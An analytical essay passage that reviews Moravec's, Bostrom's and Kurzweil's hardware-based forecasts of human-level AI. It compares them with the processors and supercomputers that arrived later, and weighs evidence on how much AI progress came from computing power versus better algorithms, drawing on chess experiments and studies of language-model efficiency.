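Moravec had used this method before, and the result was badly wrong. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, revised in 1978, Moravec (1976) estimated that the computers in AI laboratories, where the PDP-10 was standard, were about a million times too slow to match a human nervous system. He reckoned that someone could already assemble a computer somewhat weaker than the PDP-10 for $1,000 at bulk prices, so a million dollars would buy a thousand of them.

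Moravec then extrapolated from the price of an electronic switch, which had been falling tenfold every five years. He expected it to fall a hundredfold over the next five years, because cheap processors were about to go into cars and washing machines, and then the usual tenfold over the five years after that. After this thousandfold fall, in about ten years, a million dollars would buy the equivalent of a million small computers and put human equivalence "within reach".

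Moravec's own later figures show that the thousandfold fall in the price of computing had not happened by 1990. He recalled that $1,000 bought 1 MIPS in a low-end personal computer that year. The PDP-10 ran at just under 1 MIPS, so $1,000 bought little more in 1990 than he had thought it bought in 1978. His starting point probably explains part of the error, since he had priced components bought in large quantities, not complete computers that people could buy.

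Between the two forecasts, he also raised his estimate of the computing power needed. His first figure, a million PDP-10s, comes to a little under a million MIPS, about a hundredth of the figure he gave for the brain in 1998. He lowered the price at which he expected the machines to matter from $1 million to $1,000. Together, these changes require about 17 more doublings of computing power per dollar, which is why the same method gave the late 1980s the first time and the 2020s the second.

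In the earlier essay, Moravec barely separated the hardware date from the arrival of intelligent machines. He compared AI to flight, where "with enough power anything will fly", and expected abundant computing to let researchers try crude methods and improve them by experiment. By 1998 he was less consistent. He told one of his commentators that he was working towards "AI around 2020", but in the paper itself he pictured computing power as a flood rising over a landscape of human abilities. Social interaction was among the highest peaks, which he thought the flood would cover within another half century. Machines would only then "interact as intelligently as any human on any subject". This second passage is more relevant to the Turing test, which depends on conversation, and it predicts success by about 2048, some twenty years after the hardware.

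### Bostrom's dates and postscripts

Bostrom based his forecast on the fastest computer available regardless of cost, which in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10^12 operations per second. He calculated that supercomputers would reach Moravec's 10^14 between 2004 and 2008, and his own upper figure of 10^17 between 2015 and 2024. (With an 18-month doubling time, the last date should be about 2022.) He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines.

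Bostrom estimated separately when the software would be ready. He thought researchers could copy the brain's basic learning methods without modelling it in detail, and that neuroscience might know enough for this in about fifteen years, by 2012. He based this estimate, which he called "a wild guess", on how quickly the field had grown since 1982 and on evidence that the cortex starts out fairly uniform, which would leave programmers few innate structures to copy.

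Bostrom then added four postscripts, which make his paper unusually easy to check. In 2000 he thought hardware was slightly ahead of schedule, because IBM was planning a computer called Blue Gene that would exceed 10^15 operations per second by about 2005. The version running in October 2005 had reached 2.6 × 10^14, about a quarter of the planned speed but still more than Moravec's figure for the brain and within the range Bostrom had predicted.

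No general artificial intelligence arrived with this hardware. Bostrom remarked in the same postscript that there seemed to have been no dramatic breakthrough in recent years. In 2008 he explained that he had only meant to set out the case for superhuman AI by 2033, which he thought less than 50 per cent likely. His hardware date was right, but for years afterwards the best computers exceeded 10^14 operations per second and nobody knew how to make them think. This counts against the claim that the software soon follows the hardware, at least for machines that few AI researchers could use and at the lower estimate of the brain's speed.

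### Kurzweil's dates from 1990 to 2005

Kurzweil's first forecast did not depend on hardware, and he supported it with neither an estimate of the brain's speed nor a price curve for computing. In *Passing the Turing Test*, a chapter of his 1990 book *The Age of Intelligent Machines*, he argued that machines would not pass on any single day. He expected the first reports of a machine passing the full test, with naive judges and short conversations, in the first decade of the 21st century, followed by decades of argument about the method. He expected a pass that no reasonable expert would dispute between 2020 and 2070.

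By 1999, in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil had adopted the hardware method. He predicted that a $1,000 computer would match the brain by around 2020 and that machines would routinely pass the Turing test by 2029, a date near the early end of the fifty-year range he had given in 1990.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), Kurzweil estimated that $1,000 would buy computing power equal to a human brain's by around 2023. His mathematical model assumes that better computers help engineers design still better ones, so the growth rate itself increases. Elsewhere in the essay he gave a date of about 2020 for personal computers, without explaining the difference. But he wrote that hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition".

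Kurzweil's 2005 book gives the fullest version of this argument. He took 10^16 calculations per second as a cautious figure for the brain and read a date of 2025 off his chart of personal computers. Since the computers of 2005 performed a little over 10^9, this required a doubling about every ten months for twenty years. He then moved the date earlier, to around 2020, arguing that specialized chips could give a thousandfold advantage on repetitive calculations and that at least 99 per cent of the computing capacity on the Internet was unused. He expected the software to take "about a decade longer". Elsewhere in the book he predicted good software models of human intelligence by the mid-2020s and machines that pass the Turing test by the end of that decade.

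Kurzweil also relied on extrapolation to argue that the software would be ready. The resolution of brain scanners was doubling every year, databases of brain measurements were growing at about the same rate, and working models of brain regions followed soon after the data. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* objects that he never compared this progress with that of hardware or measured it in years. This is a serious gap because a scanner's resolution can double every year while researchers remain unsure what the neurons it shows are doing, and Kurzweil had no estimate of how many doublings understanding would take.

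| Forecast | Speed and price | Hardware date | Human-level performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | A million PDP-10s for $1 million | About 1988 | Soon after the hardware |
| Kurzweil, 1990 | None given | None given | 2020 to 2070 |
| Bostrom, 1998 | 10^14 to 10^17, best supercomputer | 2004 to 2024 | Software by about 2012, as a guess |
| Moravec, 1998 | 10^14 for $1,000 | 2020s | About 2020, or within fifty years |
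| Kurzweil, 1999 | 2 × 10^16 for $1,000 | About 2020 | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | 10^16 for $1,000 | About 2020 | End of the 2020s |

### Would anyone pay for a supercomputer?

Moravec's dates are later than Bostrom's mainly because he did not expect anyone to use a supercomputer for AI. David Villa, another commentator in the exchange with Hanson, thought there were at least two good reasons to spend twenty million dollars on it. First, success would prove that human-level machine intelligence was possible, which serious thinkers such as Roger Penrose doubted, and physicists spent vastly more on testing their theories. Second, if twenty million dollars brought a machine close to human level, thirty or forty million might take it beyond. That machine could then improve itself, eventually leading to very cheap and very powerful minds.

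Moravec replied that governments had shown little interest in atomic physics until it produced a bomb, and that hardly anyone expected anything comparable from AI. He also thought Villa's price was too low. Someone who buys a supercomputer must also keep it running, so the project would cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars. Since computing power grew exponentially with time but only in proportion to spending, he preferred waiting for cheaper machines to campaigning for a crash programme that might bring AI "a few years sooner".

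Moravec thought it implausible that companies would spend heavily on computing for AI research, and for about two decades he was right, though in 1998 he speculated that Microsoft or someone else might decide to give its researchers much more computing power. Companies then began spending on that scale. In 2019 Microsoft invested $1 billion in the AI company OpenAI, and it later built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that training the language model GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million.

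A developer with $100 million can buy 100,000 times as much computing as someone with $1,000. That is 16.6 doublings, so if prices halve every 18 months, the person with $1,000 would have to wait about 25 years to buy the same amount. Moravec's contrast between exponential time and linear money is therefore correct for a budget that doubles or triples, but not for one that grows by a factor of thousands.

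A company that has trained a model can also run many copies and sell their answers to millions of customers, whereas Moravec had assumed that a developer would use a supercomputer to imitate just one person. Training can therefore be worthwhile even if it costs more than one person's wages.

Neither Moravec nor Villa quite predicted why people would invest in machine intelligence. Moravec expected commercial investment to far exceed any government programme, which is close to what happened, but he thought the product would be household and industrial robots. Villa expected people to pay for a proof or for a self-improving machine, but much of the money has come from investors who expect to sell a useful service.

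### The forecasts against the processors of the 2020s

Moravec predicted 100 million MIPS in home computers before 2030. The graphics card now does the most arithmetic in a home computer, performing the same operation on thousands of numbers at once. Adjusted for US inflation, $1,000 in 1998 was worth almost $2,000 in early 2025. Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 5090 graphics card in January 2025 at a list price of $1,999. It can perform about 1.05 × 10^14 FLOP/s, counting 32-bit additions and multiplications.

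If one FLOP counts as one instruction, hardware reached Moravec's figure in the decade he named. Going from 500 MIPS to this speed took 17.7 doublings in 27 years, or one about every 18 months. That was slower than the 12-month doubling of the late 1990s, and growth did not speed up as he thought it might, but his forecast had allowed enough time for the slower pace.

A stricter accounting is less favourable, because the price covers only the card and a buyer also needs the rest of the computer. MIPS also measures how fast a machine runs ordinary programs, whereas a graphics card approaches its top speed only on work that divides into many identical steps. Moravec made this distinction when he rated Deep Blue at 3 million MIPS for chess but only 1,000 for general purposes. By the general-purpose standard, no home computer has 100 million MIPS. Counting the card's top speed still seems better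 here, because neural networks, the kind of program behind modern AI, consist mostly of the repetitive arithmetic that graphics cards do well.

The memory is much further behind. The 2025 card has 32,000 megabytes, about three thousand times less than Moravec's figure for the brain.

Kurzweil's forecast did worse. According to the essay *Halfway to the Singularity*, his forecast implied that $1,000 would buy about 10^16 operations per second in 2023, but in Kurzweil's own data the real figure was a hundred times lower. The 2025 card falls short by about the same factor at 32-bit precision. With a doubling every 18 months, closing the gap would take another ten years.

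Some of this shortfall depends on which operations one counts. Nvidia also advertises about 3.4 × 10^15 operations per second for the same card, but those are operations on 4-bit numbers, and half of them are multiplications by zero that the chip skips. By this count, the card reaches about a third of Kurzweil's 10^16. There is some case for counting this way, since for the years after 2000 Kurzweil had explicitly assumed simple neural-network calculations, which he thought would be at least a hundred times cheaper than conventional ones. But a forecaster who chooses the operation after the event can change the result by a factor of 32, or five doublings, on the same machine.

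The forecasts for supercomputers were more accurate. Kurzweil expected one to reach 10^16 operations per second early in the 2010s, and Japan's K computer did so in 2011. The American machine Summit reached Bostrom's upper figure of 10^17 in 2018, well inside his range. Both machines were measured on a standard test using 64-bit arithmetic. However, a supercomputer record is an easier target than a price, because a government can reach it sooner by spending more.

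On Moravec's figure, cheap hardware as fast as the brain and machines that could pass some versions of the Turing test arrived within a few years of each other. But companies used thousands of processors at once, rather than home computers, to train the language models that passed, so the timing supports the hardware thesis less than it seems to.

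## Did past AI performance follow computing power?

A price trend can indicate when the hardware will be available, but a forecast of machine intelligence also needs a reason to expect better programs once it is. Moravec looked for that reason in the history of AI, claiming that AI programs had improved about as fast as the computers available to researchers, and had barely improved while those computers stayed the same.

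### Robot vision and the years at 1 MIPS

Moravec's first evidence came from robot vision, the field he worked in. He reviewed thirty years of vision programs and listed what each tenfold increase in computing speed had made possible or soon would.

| Speed | What a vision program can do |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Track a white line or spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as cruise missiles and early self-driving vans did |
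| 100 MIPS | Follow less predictable features, such as roads |
| 1,000 MIPS | Form a coarse three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

The last row is partly a calculation. Programs that found objects in clutter took about an hour at 10 MIPS, so a computer a thousand times faster would need about four seconds. That speed would make the existing programs useful to a robot that has to act on what it sees. The table is good evidence that each task needed a certain amount of computing with the methods of the time, but it cannot rule out that someone would find a method that needed less.

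Faster computers also changed how people wrote programs. At the end of the 1980s, when ordinary machines reached 10 MIPS, programs could read most printed text using hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Programs that learned unusual typefaces from examples appeared once computers passed 100 MIPS. Speech recognition programs also began to learn from examples. Sphinx II, a 1992 program from Carnegie Mellon University, ran at about 115 MIPS, but it also needed hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers to learn to recognize words.

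Many AI researchers thought human-level machines were centuries away because fifty years of work had produced so little. Moravec replied that for thirty of those years they had been using computers of the same speed. Computers became a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990, but a typical AI program had about 1 MIPS throughout. The machines running these programs became cheaper instead of faster. A computer of roughly that speed cost a few million dollars in the 1960s, $100,000 in the early 1980s, $10,000 a few years later and $1,000 in 1990. Military funding fell sharply at the end of the Vietnam War, and when money returned in the 1980s, more research groups shared it. Moravec also blamed a lingering opinion that the early machines should have been fast enough.

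After 1990 the speed available to an AI program roughly doubled every year, reaching 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. Robots, which could not reliably cross a room in the 1980s, were now driving across the country. In 1996 the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to settle for sixty years. The proof took five weeks at 50 MIPS and would have taken almost five years at 1 MIPS.

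At least in chess, software improved while computing power stood still. This complicates what looks like a natural experiment, in which AI stalled and then advanced along with computing power. In the late 1950s Alex Bernstein's chess program ran on an IBM 704, one of the largest computers of its day, and by Moravec's account it played atrociously. According to the Computer History Museum's *Micros Become Masters*, the program Sargon played like a very good high-school player in 1980 on a Z80, a cheap microprocessor. Both machines ran at less than 1 MIPS. In 1978 Sargon had also beaten a program running on a six-million-dollar mainframe, though a single game is weak evidence.

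### Deep Blue and Kasparov's efficiency

Moravec saw chess as an exception that supported his view that AI performance follows computing power. Computer companies wanted publicity, so they lent chess programmers their best machines when most AI researchers had nothing comparable. Chess programs went from dreadful to world-champion standard in forty years, while the number of move sequences they could examine grew ten-million-fold. Moravec credited some of the improvement to "a handful of good ideas" but more of it to the speed.

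Moravec also used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. Chess programs on ordinary computers used about 16,000 instructions for each position, so an ordinary computer would have needed 3.2 × 10^12 instructions a second, or about 3 million MIPS, to match that speed. This is about one-thirtieth of his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the whole brain.

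A machine with a thirtieth of the brain's estimated speed had matched the best human player. To reconcile the two figures, Moravec supposed that Kasparov could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of one-thirtieth, which he called plausible for someone who was probably the best player ever. The reasoning amounts to one equation with two unknowns:

brain's speed × efficiency at chess = 3 million MIPS

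Nobody has measured what fraction of his brain's computing power Kasparov used to play chess. If the brain runs at 4 million MIPS, the lowest figure from scaling up the retina by volume, he used three-quarters of it. If it runs at 10^10 MIPS, Sandberg's estimate, he used one part in 3,300. Moravec's figure of one-thirtieth seems no more natural than either, and he got it by dividing the two numbers he wanted to reconcile. At most, the match rules out a brain slower than 3 million MIPS, and even that assumes nobody could play as well with fewer instructions.

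The match was also a weak measure of playing strength. Kasparov had won the previous year, and he lost the six-game 1997 match by one game. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* points out that the result does not show Deep Blue was the stronger player overall. The best machine did not overtake the best human until 2006, according to the Swedish Chess Computer Association's ratings.

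### Modern chess programs on old computers

Chess is useful for this question because old and new programs can play each other on computers of any speed. The Elo rating system puts the results on a common scale, on which a player rated 200 points higher than an opponent is expected to score about 76 per cent.

In 2019 and 2020 Hippke slowed down Stockfish 8, one of the strongest chess programs, to see how little computing it needed. He had it play thousands of games against slower versions of itself and against older programs. Hippke (2020) reported in *Measuring hardware overhang* that Stockfish fell to Kasparov's level, a rating of about 2,850, at 68 MIPS. A 1994 home computer with a 486 processor ran at about 70 MIPS.

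That is about 44,000 times less than Moravec's figure for Deep Blue. Repeating his calculation with the newer program would put Kasparov's efficiency at about one part in 1.5 million. The result depends on which chess program is used, so the calculation can't be used to check estimates of the brain's speed.

The factor of 44,000 overstates how much chess software improved, because IBM built Deep Blue for raw speed, with simple software. Hippke compared the best home-computer programs of each period and put the gain at a factor of 100 to 1,000, or about ten years of hardware progress.

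A year later, in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, Hippke (2021) revised the date using measurements of how many positions Stockfish examines per second on old processors. He concluded that Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1997 home computer. Ordinary programs on ordinary machines reached that level in about 2006.

His published numbers suggest that the first date was closer. Stockfish needed between 68,000 and 137,000 positions per move to play at a rating of 2,850. A 1995 Pentium processor examined 6,200 positions a second, or about 140,000 in the 22.5 seconds per move that he used to calibrate the ratings. The Pentium would therefore have been fast enough two years before the Deep Blue match, provided it had enough memory.

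In the same experiment, halving the computing power lowered Stockfish's rating by only 14 points near the top of the range but by 335 at the bottom. Because a faster computer helps a slow chess program much more than a fast one, the share of progress due to hardware depends on the level of play at which one measures it.

A fair test of software progress runs new programs on old computers and old programs on new ones. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) distinguished programs that are better on any machine from those that are better because they were designed for big machines. He proposed two matches and offered up to $10,000 to anyone who ran them well. The first would measure how little computing power the new program needs to beat the old one running at its usual speed. The second would measure how much the old program needs to beat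 the new one running at modern speed. Each match gives a ratio of the old program's computing power to the new one's. If the ratio is much larger in the second match, adaptation to bigger computers accounts for much of the apparent progress in software.

The second match can be too one-sided to show how far apart the programs are. When Hippke ran Rebel 6, a 1990s program, on a modern computer, it lost all thousand of its games against a current version of Stockfish. He instead compared two versions of Stockfish released eight years apart. In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, Hippke (2021) found that the 2013 version needed 32 times as much computing to match the 2021 version, while good home processors had become only 8 times faster. He credited hardware with 30 to 50 per cent of the gain in rating and software with the rest. The games were all very short, and he assumed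 that longer ones would give similar results.

These tests show that chess programs did not improve only because computers did, but software progress still depended partly on hardware. Developers test changes to Stockfish by playing large numbers of fast games, and faster computers let them play more. Christiano wanted to exclude any knowledge in the new program that had taken more computing to produce than the old program's developers had available, including tables of solved endgames and anything learned from huge numbers of games. The Go program KataGo is an extreme case. One commenter on his proposal noted that, once trained, it plays at a strong amateur level on a single processor core while hardly searching ahead, a level older programs could not reach even on large clusters. But training such a network on the computers of twenty years earlier would have been impractical.

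### Hanson's objections

Hanson, an economist, raised two objections to Moravec's history in 1998. He first asked whose computer was supposed to determine the rate of progress. If progress depends on the speed of the typical researcher's machine, a funder could speed it up by dismissing most researchers and buying supercomputers for the rest. If it depends on the fastest machine that any AI researcher can use, then the figure of 1 MIPS for typical machines is irrelevant, and Moravec needed to show that the fastest machine's speed had not increased either. Hanson thought some researchers had used the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors, before 1990.

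Moravec answered the second possibility from experience. A few AI laboratories did get Connection Machines, but the processors exchanged data so slowly that most programs ran badly on them. During a sabbatical in 1992, he tried half a dozen ways of fitting his robot-mapping program onto one with 4,096 processors and never got more than about 40 MIPS, compared with 20 on his desktop workstation. His answer is a good one for that machine, and it shows that a computer's advertised speed may be a poor guide to what a researcher can do with it.

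Moravec was less convincing about the first possibility. He said that giving 99 per cent of the equipment to 1 per cent of the laboratories would have put them about seven years ahead, but that the political fallout would probably have cut funding by 90 per cent. Hanson pointed out that this would still be worthwhile on Moravec's theory, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers leaves each of them with ten times as much.

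Moravec sketched a model in which a thousand researchers succeed in year 20, while 125 might succeed in year 17 and ten in year 14. He had doubts about the ten because he compared AI research to evolution, which by his reckoning produced human intelligence in at most 10^18 trials. He thought many of the useful contributions came from luck.

Hanson found that the model lacked a formula that economists call a production function. With that formula and the number of trials needed, one could work out the best research plan. He added that if large teams were as efficient as small ones, the best plan would be to stop all research immediately and hire millions of people on the day the hardware became cheap enough. Few people would accept that plan, which suggests that some discoveries have to come one after another, however many people are working, a constraint that Moravec's model leaves out.

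Hanson also objected to Moravec's choice of examples. Performance in chess, image analysis, speech and handwriting had tracked the speed of computers, but many AI researchers had avoided these fields because they seemed to need so much computing. They had chosen problems where the difficulty was how much a program had to know. If they were right about what made each kind of problem difficult, Moravec had drawn his evidence from the fields most likely to support him.

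This matters for the Turing test because a judge can ask about anything, so a machine needs a great deal of knowledge to answer. Moravec replied that AI's founders had made a "giant mistake" in trying to copy only the conscious surface of human thought. He said most intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether faster hardware would also speed up gathering that knowledge. Moravec did not answer directly, but said he expected a commercial robot industry to pay for the necessary experiments and data.

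Language models later got much of their knowledge from text people had already written, so robots did not have to collect it first. This partly vindicates Moravec, because extracting knowledge from so much text takes enormous computing power. It also supports Hanson, because the text had to exist and somebody had to find a way to learn from it.

### Fast machines with little to show

Duch's counterexample to Moravec's history was Japan's Fifth Generation project, a government programme of the 1980s to build computers for logical reasoning. The project advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, but Duch said that "not much came out of it". He thought the classical problems of AI lay in representing complicated knowledge, giving a machine common sense and dealing with time and space, rather than in speed. Speed had worked well in chess because a program can represent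 the game as a branching set of moves and search it. Go was already much harder, and everyday thinking was harder still.

Moravec answered by asking whether a mouse could achieve human intelligence. A mouse's brain is only a thousand times smaller than a person's, but the computers used in AI research had been about a hundred million times less powerful than a human brain. By his figures, the Fifth Generation machines were much too slow for their failure to be evidence of anything.

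This is consistent, but it means that almost no failure before the 2020s could count against the hardware thesis. It also doesn't explain why greater speed produced visible progress in vision and speech but so little in reasoning. Moravec argued that perception and movement had evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and that machines would have to develop the same foundation before they could reason like people. Duch could equally say that researchers had found workable methods for vision and speech but not yet for general reasoning.

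### Sutton and Brooks

The argument resumed in 2019 between two other senior researchers. Richard Sutton is known for his work on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. Sutton (2019) argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that use more computing had far outperformed methods that rely on human knowledge.

He attributed this to the length of a research project. Over a few years a researcher has roughly the same amount of computing power, so the easiest way to improve a program is to build in what people know about the problem. This is satisfying and works at first, but then progress levels off. Meanwhile computing gets cheaper, and a general program that can use the extra power overtakes the specialized one.

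Most computer chess researchers had wanted programs that drew on human understanding of the game, and they were dismayed when deep search beat Kasparov. About twenty years later, programs succeeded at Go by combining search with learning from games they played against themselves. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition, statistical methods beat programs that contained expert knowledge of words, speech sounds and the vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced programs that looked for edges and simple shapes.

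Sutton gives computing more credit than most people do, but his position differs from Moravec's. He names two kinds of method, search and learning, that keep improving as computing grows, and somebody had to invent useful versions of both. In Go, for example, programs improved markedly in 2006 after researchers introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many possible continuations, partly at random. Its inventors could then make good use of supercomputers. The later history of chess fits Sutton's view less well, since programmers kept finding ways to match Deep Blue's strength with far less computing.

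The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within about a week in *A Better Lesson*, objecting that Sutton had overlooked the knowledge people still build into AI systems. Neural networks that label photographs work well because their designers built in the fact that an object can appear anywhere in a picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this for itself would take many orders of magnitude more computing. People also design each network, plan its training and label the examples. Brooks called it "sleight of hand" not to count this work.

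He also described what happens when designers leave something out. One network for self-driving cars mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45-mile-per-hour speed limit sign. No person would do that, because people know that stop signs are red, and they recognize red in any light. The network had not learned to do so, even after training on tens of millions of images.

Brooks wanted researchers to count all the people, money and energy that a solution uses. He said a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts, while a human brain uses 20. He thought it unsustainable that only very large companies could afford to train the biggest networks, but so far those companies have kept paying, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. Brooks's point about human work has held up better. Sutton wanted researchers to build in only the methods that let a machine discover things for itself, but people still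 have to design those methods, and computer prices can't be used to predict when they will finish.

### When hardware, money, data and ideas grow together

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) is the most systematic attempt to measure how much computing power contributed to AI performance. In computer chess records from 1957 to 2019, each tenfold increase in computing power went with a gain of 242 Elo points, and differences in computing power accounted for 88 per cent of the variation in ratings. In Go the gain was almost the same, 246 points, but computing power accounted for only 49 per cent of the variation.

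The calculation cannot show that software accounts for the remaining 12 per cent of the improvement in chess. Chess ratings rose by an average of 37.6 points a year, and the computing that programs used grew by 38 per cent a year. At that rate, computing grows tenfold in about seven years, during which ratings rise by about 270 points. The figure of 242 is therefore close to the result of dividing one steady trend by the other. If software also improved steadily, the method would attribute most of its contribution to computing.

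Thompson and colleagues tried to deal with this by comparing changes from one program to the next instead of overall levels. In chess the effect then fell to 93 points and was no longer significant at the usual 5 per cent level, and computing accounted for only 3 per cent of the variation. In Go the effect was 209 points and still clearly significant. They noted that the test is strict because it gives programmers no time to learn to use a new machine.

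Experiments can test whether more computing power improves performance. Weather forecasters, for example, can run a model for two hours instead of one and see whether the forecast improves. For chess, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) describes how Ken Thompson, who built the chess machine Belle, played versions of it against each other in the 1970s that differed only in how far ahead they looked. Each extra level added about 200 rating points for players rated between 1,400 and 2,000, and less above that. Looking one level further takes about six times the speed, so a tenfold increase in speed would add roughly 260 points. More computing power therefore caused large gains in chess over that range. But Grace also cites programs from 2006 and later that differed by about 200 points on equal hardware, so better software caused gains as well.

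Even a perfect experiment may not show how much of the progress came from hardware and how much from software, because each can make the other more valuable. Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) tested this outside chess in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*. SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a complicated logical formula true, or show that there is none. The researchers gave old and new solvers the same 200 problems on computers from 1999 and 2019, with 15 minutes for each problem.

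| Problems solved out of 200 | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Best solver from 1996–2003 | 73 | 93 |
| Best solver from 2016–2019 | 106 | 195 |

Fichte and colleagues concluded that software had contributed at least as much as hardware. In their table, hardware's share depends on whether the computer or the solver is upgraded first. The new computer and new solver together solve 122 more problems than the old pair. Upgrading the computer first adds 20 of these (16 per cent), while upgrading it after the solver adds 89 (73 per cent). Neither percentage is hardware's true share, because most of the gain came from having both. One solver, from 1996, solved only three more problems on hardware twenty years newer.

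What limits AI progress can also change. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, recalled that in about 2011 AI seemed short of ideas, and he would hardly have known what to do with a computer ten times bigger (quoted in Willison, 2024). After OpenAI released the language model GPT-3 in 2020, he knew exactly what he would do with one, because simply training a larger model gave better results on many tasks. He thought this might not last. A correlation between computing power and performance that covers both periods combines years when AI seemed short of ideas with years when a bigger computer had an obvious use.

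Someone who wants only a date can still extrapolate a correlation, provided that money, data and ideas keep growing along with the hardware. However, by Moravec's own account, computers improved a hundred thousandfold between 1960 and 1990, while AI programs did not get that much more computing power because funding did not keep up.

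## How much progress comes from better algorithms?

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by holding performance fixed. They choose a level of performance, find how much computing it took to reach that level in successive years, and express the fall as a halving time:

halving time = time elapsed ÷ log₂(computing needed at first ÷ computing needed later)

For neural networks, the computing in question is usually training compute. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) calculates how much of it later networks needed to match the accuracy of AlexNet, an influential image-recognition network from 2012. By 2019 the most efficient network needed 44 times less than AlexNet had, which means the requirement halved roughly every 16 months. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made hardware 11 times more efficient.

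### Effective compute

Effective compute combines the two kinds of progress in one number, by multiplying physical computing by the efficiency gained from better algorithms. Between 2012 and 2018 the computing used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold. By 2018 the best methods also needed 25 times less computing to match AlexNet. Hernandez and Brown multiplied the two:

300,000 × 25 = 7.5 million

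On this estimate, matching the largest systems of 2018 using only the methods of 2012 would have taken 7.5 million times as much computing as the largest system of 2012 used. Measured in doublings, about 80 per cent of that growth came from more physical computing and 20 per cent from better algorithms.

Cheaper chips account for little of that 80 per cent. At one doubling every two years, Moore's law gives a factor of 8 over six years. The other factor of about 37,500 came from spending more money and running more processors at once. Better algorithms therefore contributed more than the falling price of computing, and both contributed far less than larger budgets. This is a problem for a hardware thesis that bases its date on the price of a home computer.

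The calculation is speculative, as its authors said, because it applies a gain measured on an old image-recognition task to very different systems. The gain also depends on the starting point. AlexNet reached nearly its full accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the training images, and if its developers had stopped training there, the 44-fold improvement would have been 30-fold.

Hernandez and Brown still thought that 25 was probably too low. Efficiency in machine translation had improved 61-fold in only three years. The method also measures only the gains made after someone first reaches the chosen performance, so it leaves out the ideas that made that performance possible. They guessed that scaling up an earlier game-playing network to match AlphaGo, the program that beat champions at Go, could easily have taken a thousand times as much computing as AlphaGo used.

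### Fast and slow problems

The earlier evidence came from conventional programs. Katja Grace's 2013 study *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* covered SAT solving, game playing, the factoring of large numbers, physics simulation, industrial optimization and machine learning. In many of these areas, gains from algorithms had been 50 to 100 per cent as large as gains from hardware, and improvement was fairly smooth from year to year.

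Grace warned that people tend to report on problems where progress has been fast. In SAT competitions, which publish every result, solvers improved by only 5 to 15 per cent a year. Programs for one kind of industrial optimization roughly doubled in speed every year, but that problem had attracted attention because progress on it was rapid. Hernandez and Brown add that the chief executive of a company selling these programs designed a main benchmark for them.

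She also expected easily measured qualities to improve faster than vaguer ones. Convincing a suspicious judge in conversation is one of the vaguer ones, so rates of improvement on standard benchmarks may overstate progress on the Turing test.

### Regression on published language models

Retraining a decade's worth of language models would be very expensive. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, used statistics instead. They gathered published results for about 231 models from 2012 to 2023, all tested on the same few collections of text. The score is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word. They fitted an equation of this form:

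loss = A ÷ (effective model size)^α + B ÷ (effective training data)^β

Each effective quantity is the actual quantity multiplied by a factor that grows at a constant annual rate. If a newer model predicts text better than its size and training data would suggest, the equation attributes the difference to the passage of time, and so to better methods. The computing needed to reach a given loss halved about every 8 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months.

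At that rate, efficiency would have risen 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023. Physical computing grew about a millionfold, so effective compute would have grown 22 billion-fold, with physical computing accounting for 58 per cent of the doublings. A second calculation averaged each factor's effect over the possible orders of adding them, which avoids the arbitrary choice of order that made hardware's share of SAT progress so uncertain. By this method, larger models and datasets account for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement and algorithms for 5 to 40 per cent.

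But Ho and colleagues got the 22,000-fold saving by extending a trend. They never observed a saving that large, or even a 10,000-fold one, between any two models in their data. Better methods and bigger budgets also arrived together, so their effects are hard to separate, as they are in the chess records that Thompson and colleagues studied.

The equation also treats all laboratories as having equally good methods on a given date, which the economist Parker Whitfill argued could bias the result in either direction. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho concedes that true growth might be as much as nine times slower than his own estimate. With updated data, his confidence interval for the yearly gain runs from 1.5-fold to 64-fold.

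### Estimates of up to 60-fold a year

Later studies went beyond word prediction and used tests of knowledge, reasoning and programming. These tests go out of date quickly, because early models fail every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by rating the capability of each model and the difficulty of each test on the same scale. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50 per cent. Using 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, they could compare models that had never taken the same test.

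Epoch AI lists a main estimate of 6-fold algorithmic progress a year, with a range of 2-fold to 50-fold across families of models. A simpler regression gave 20-fold, and direct comparisons between models gave estimates from 2-fold to 400-fold.

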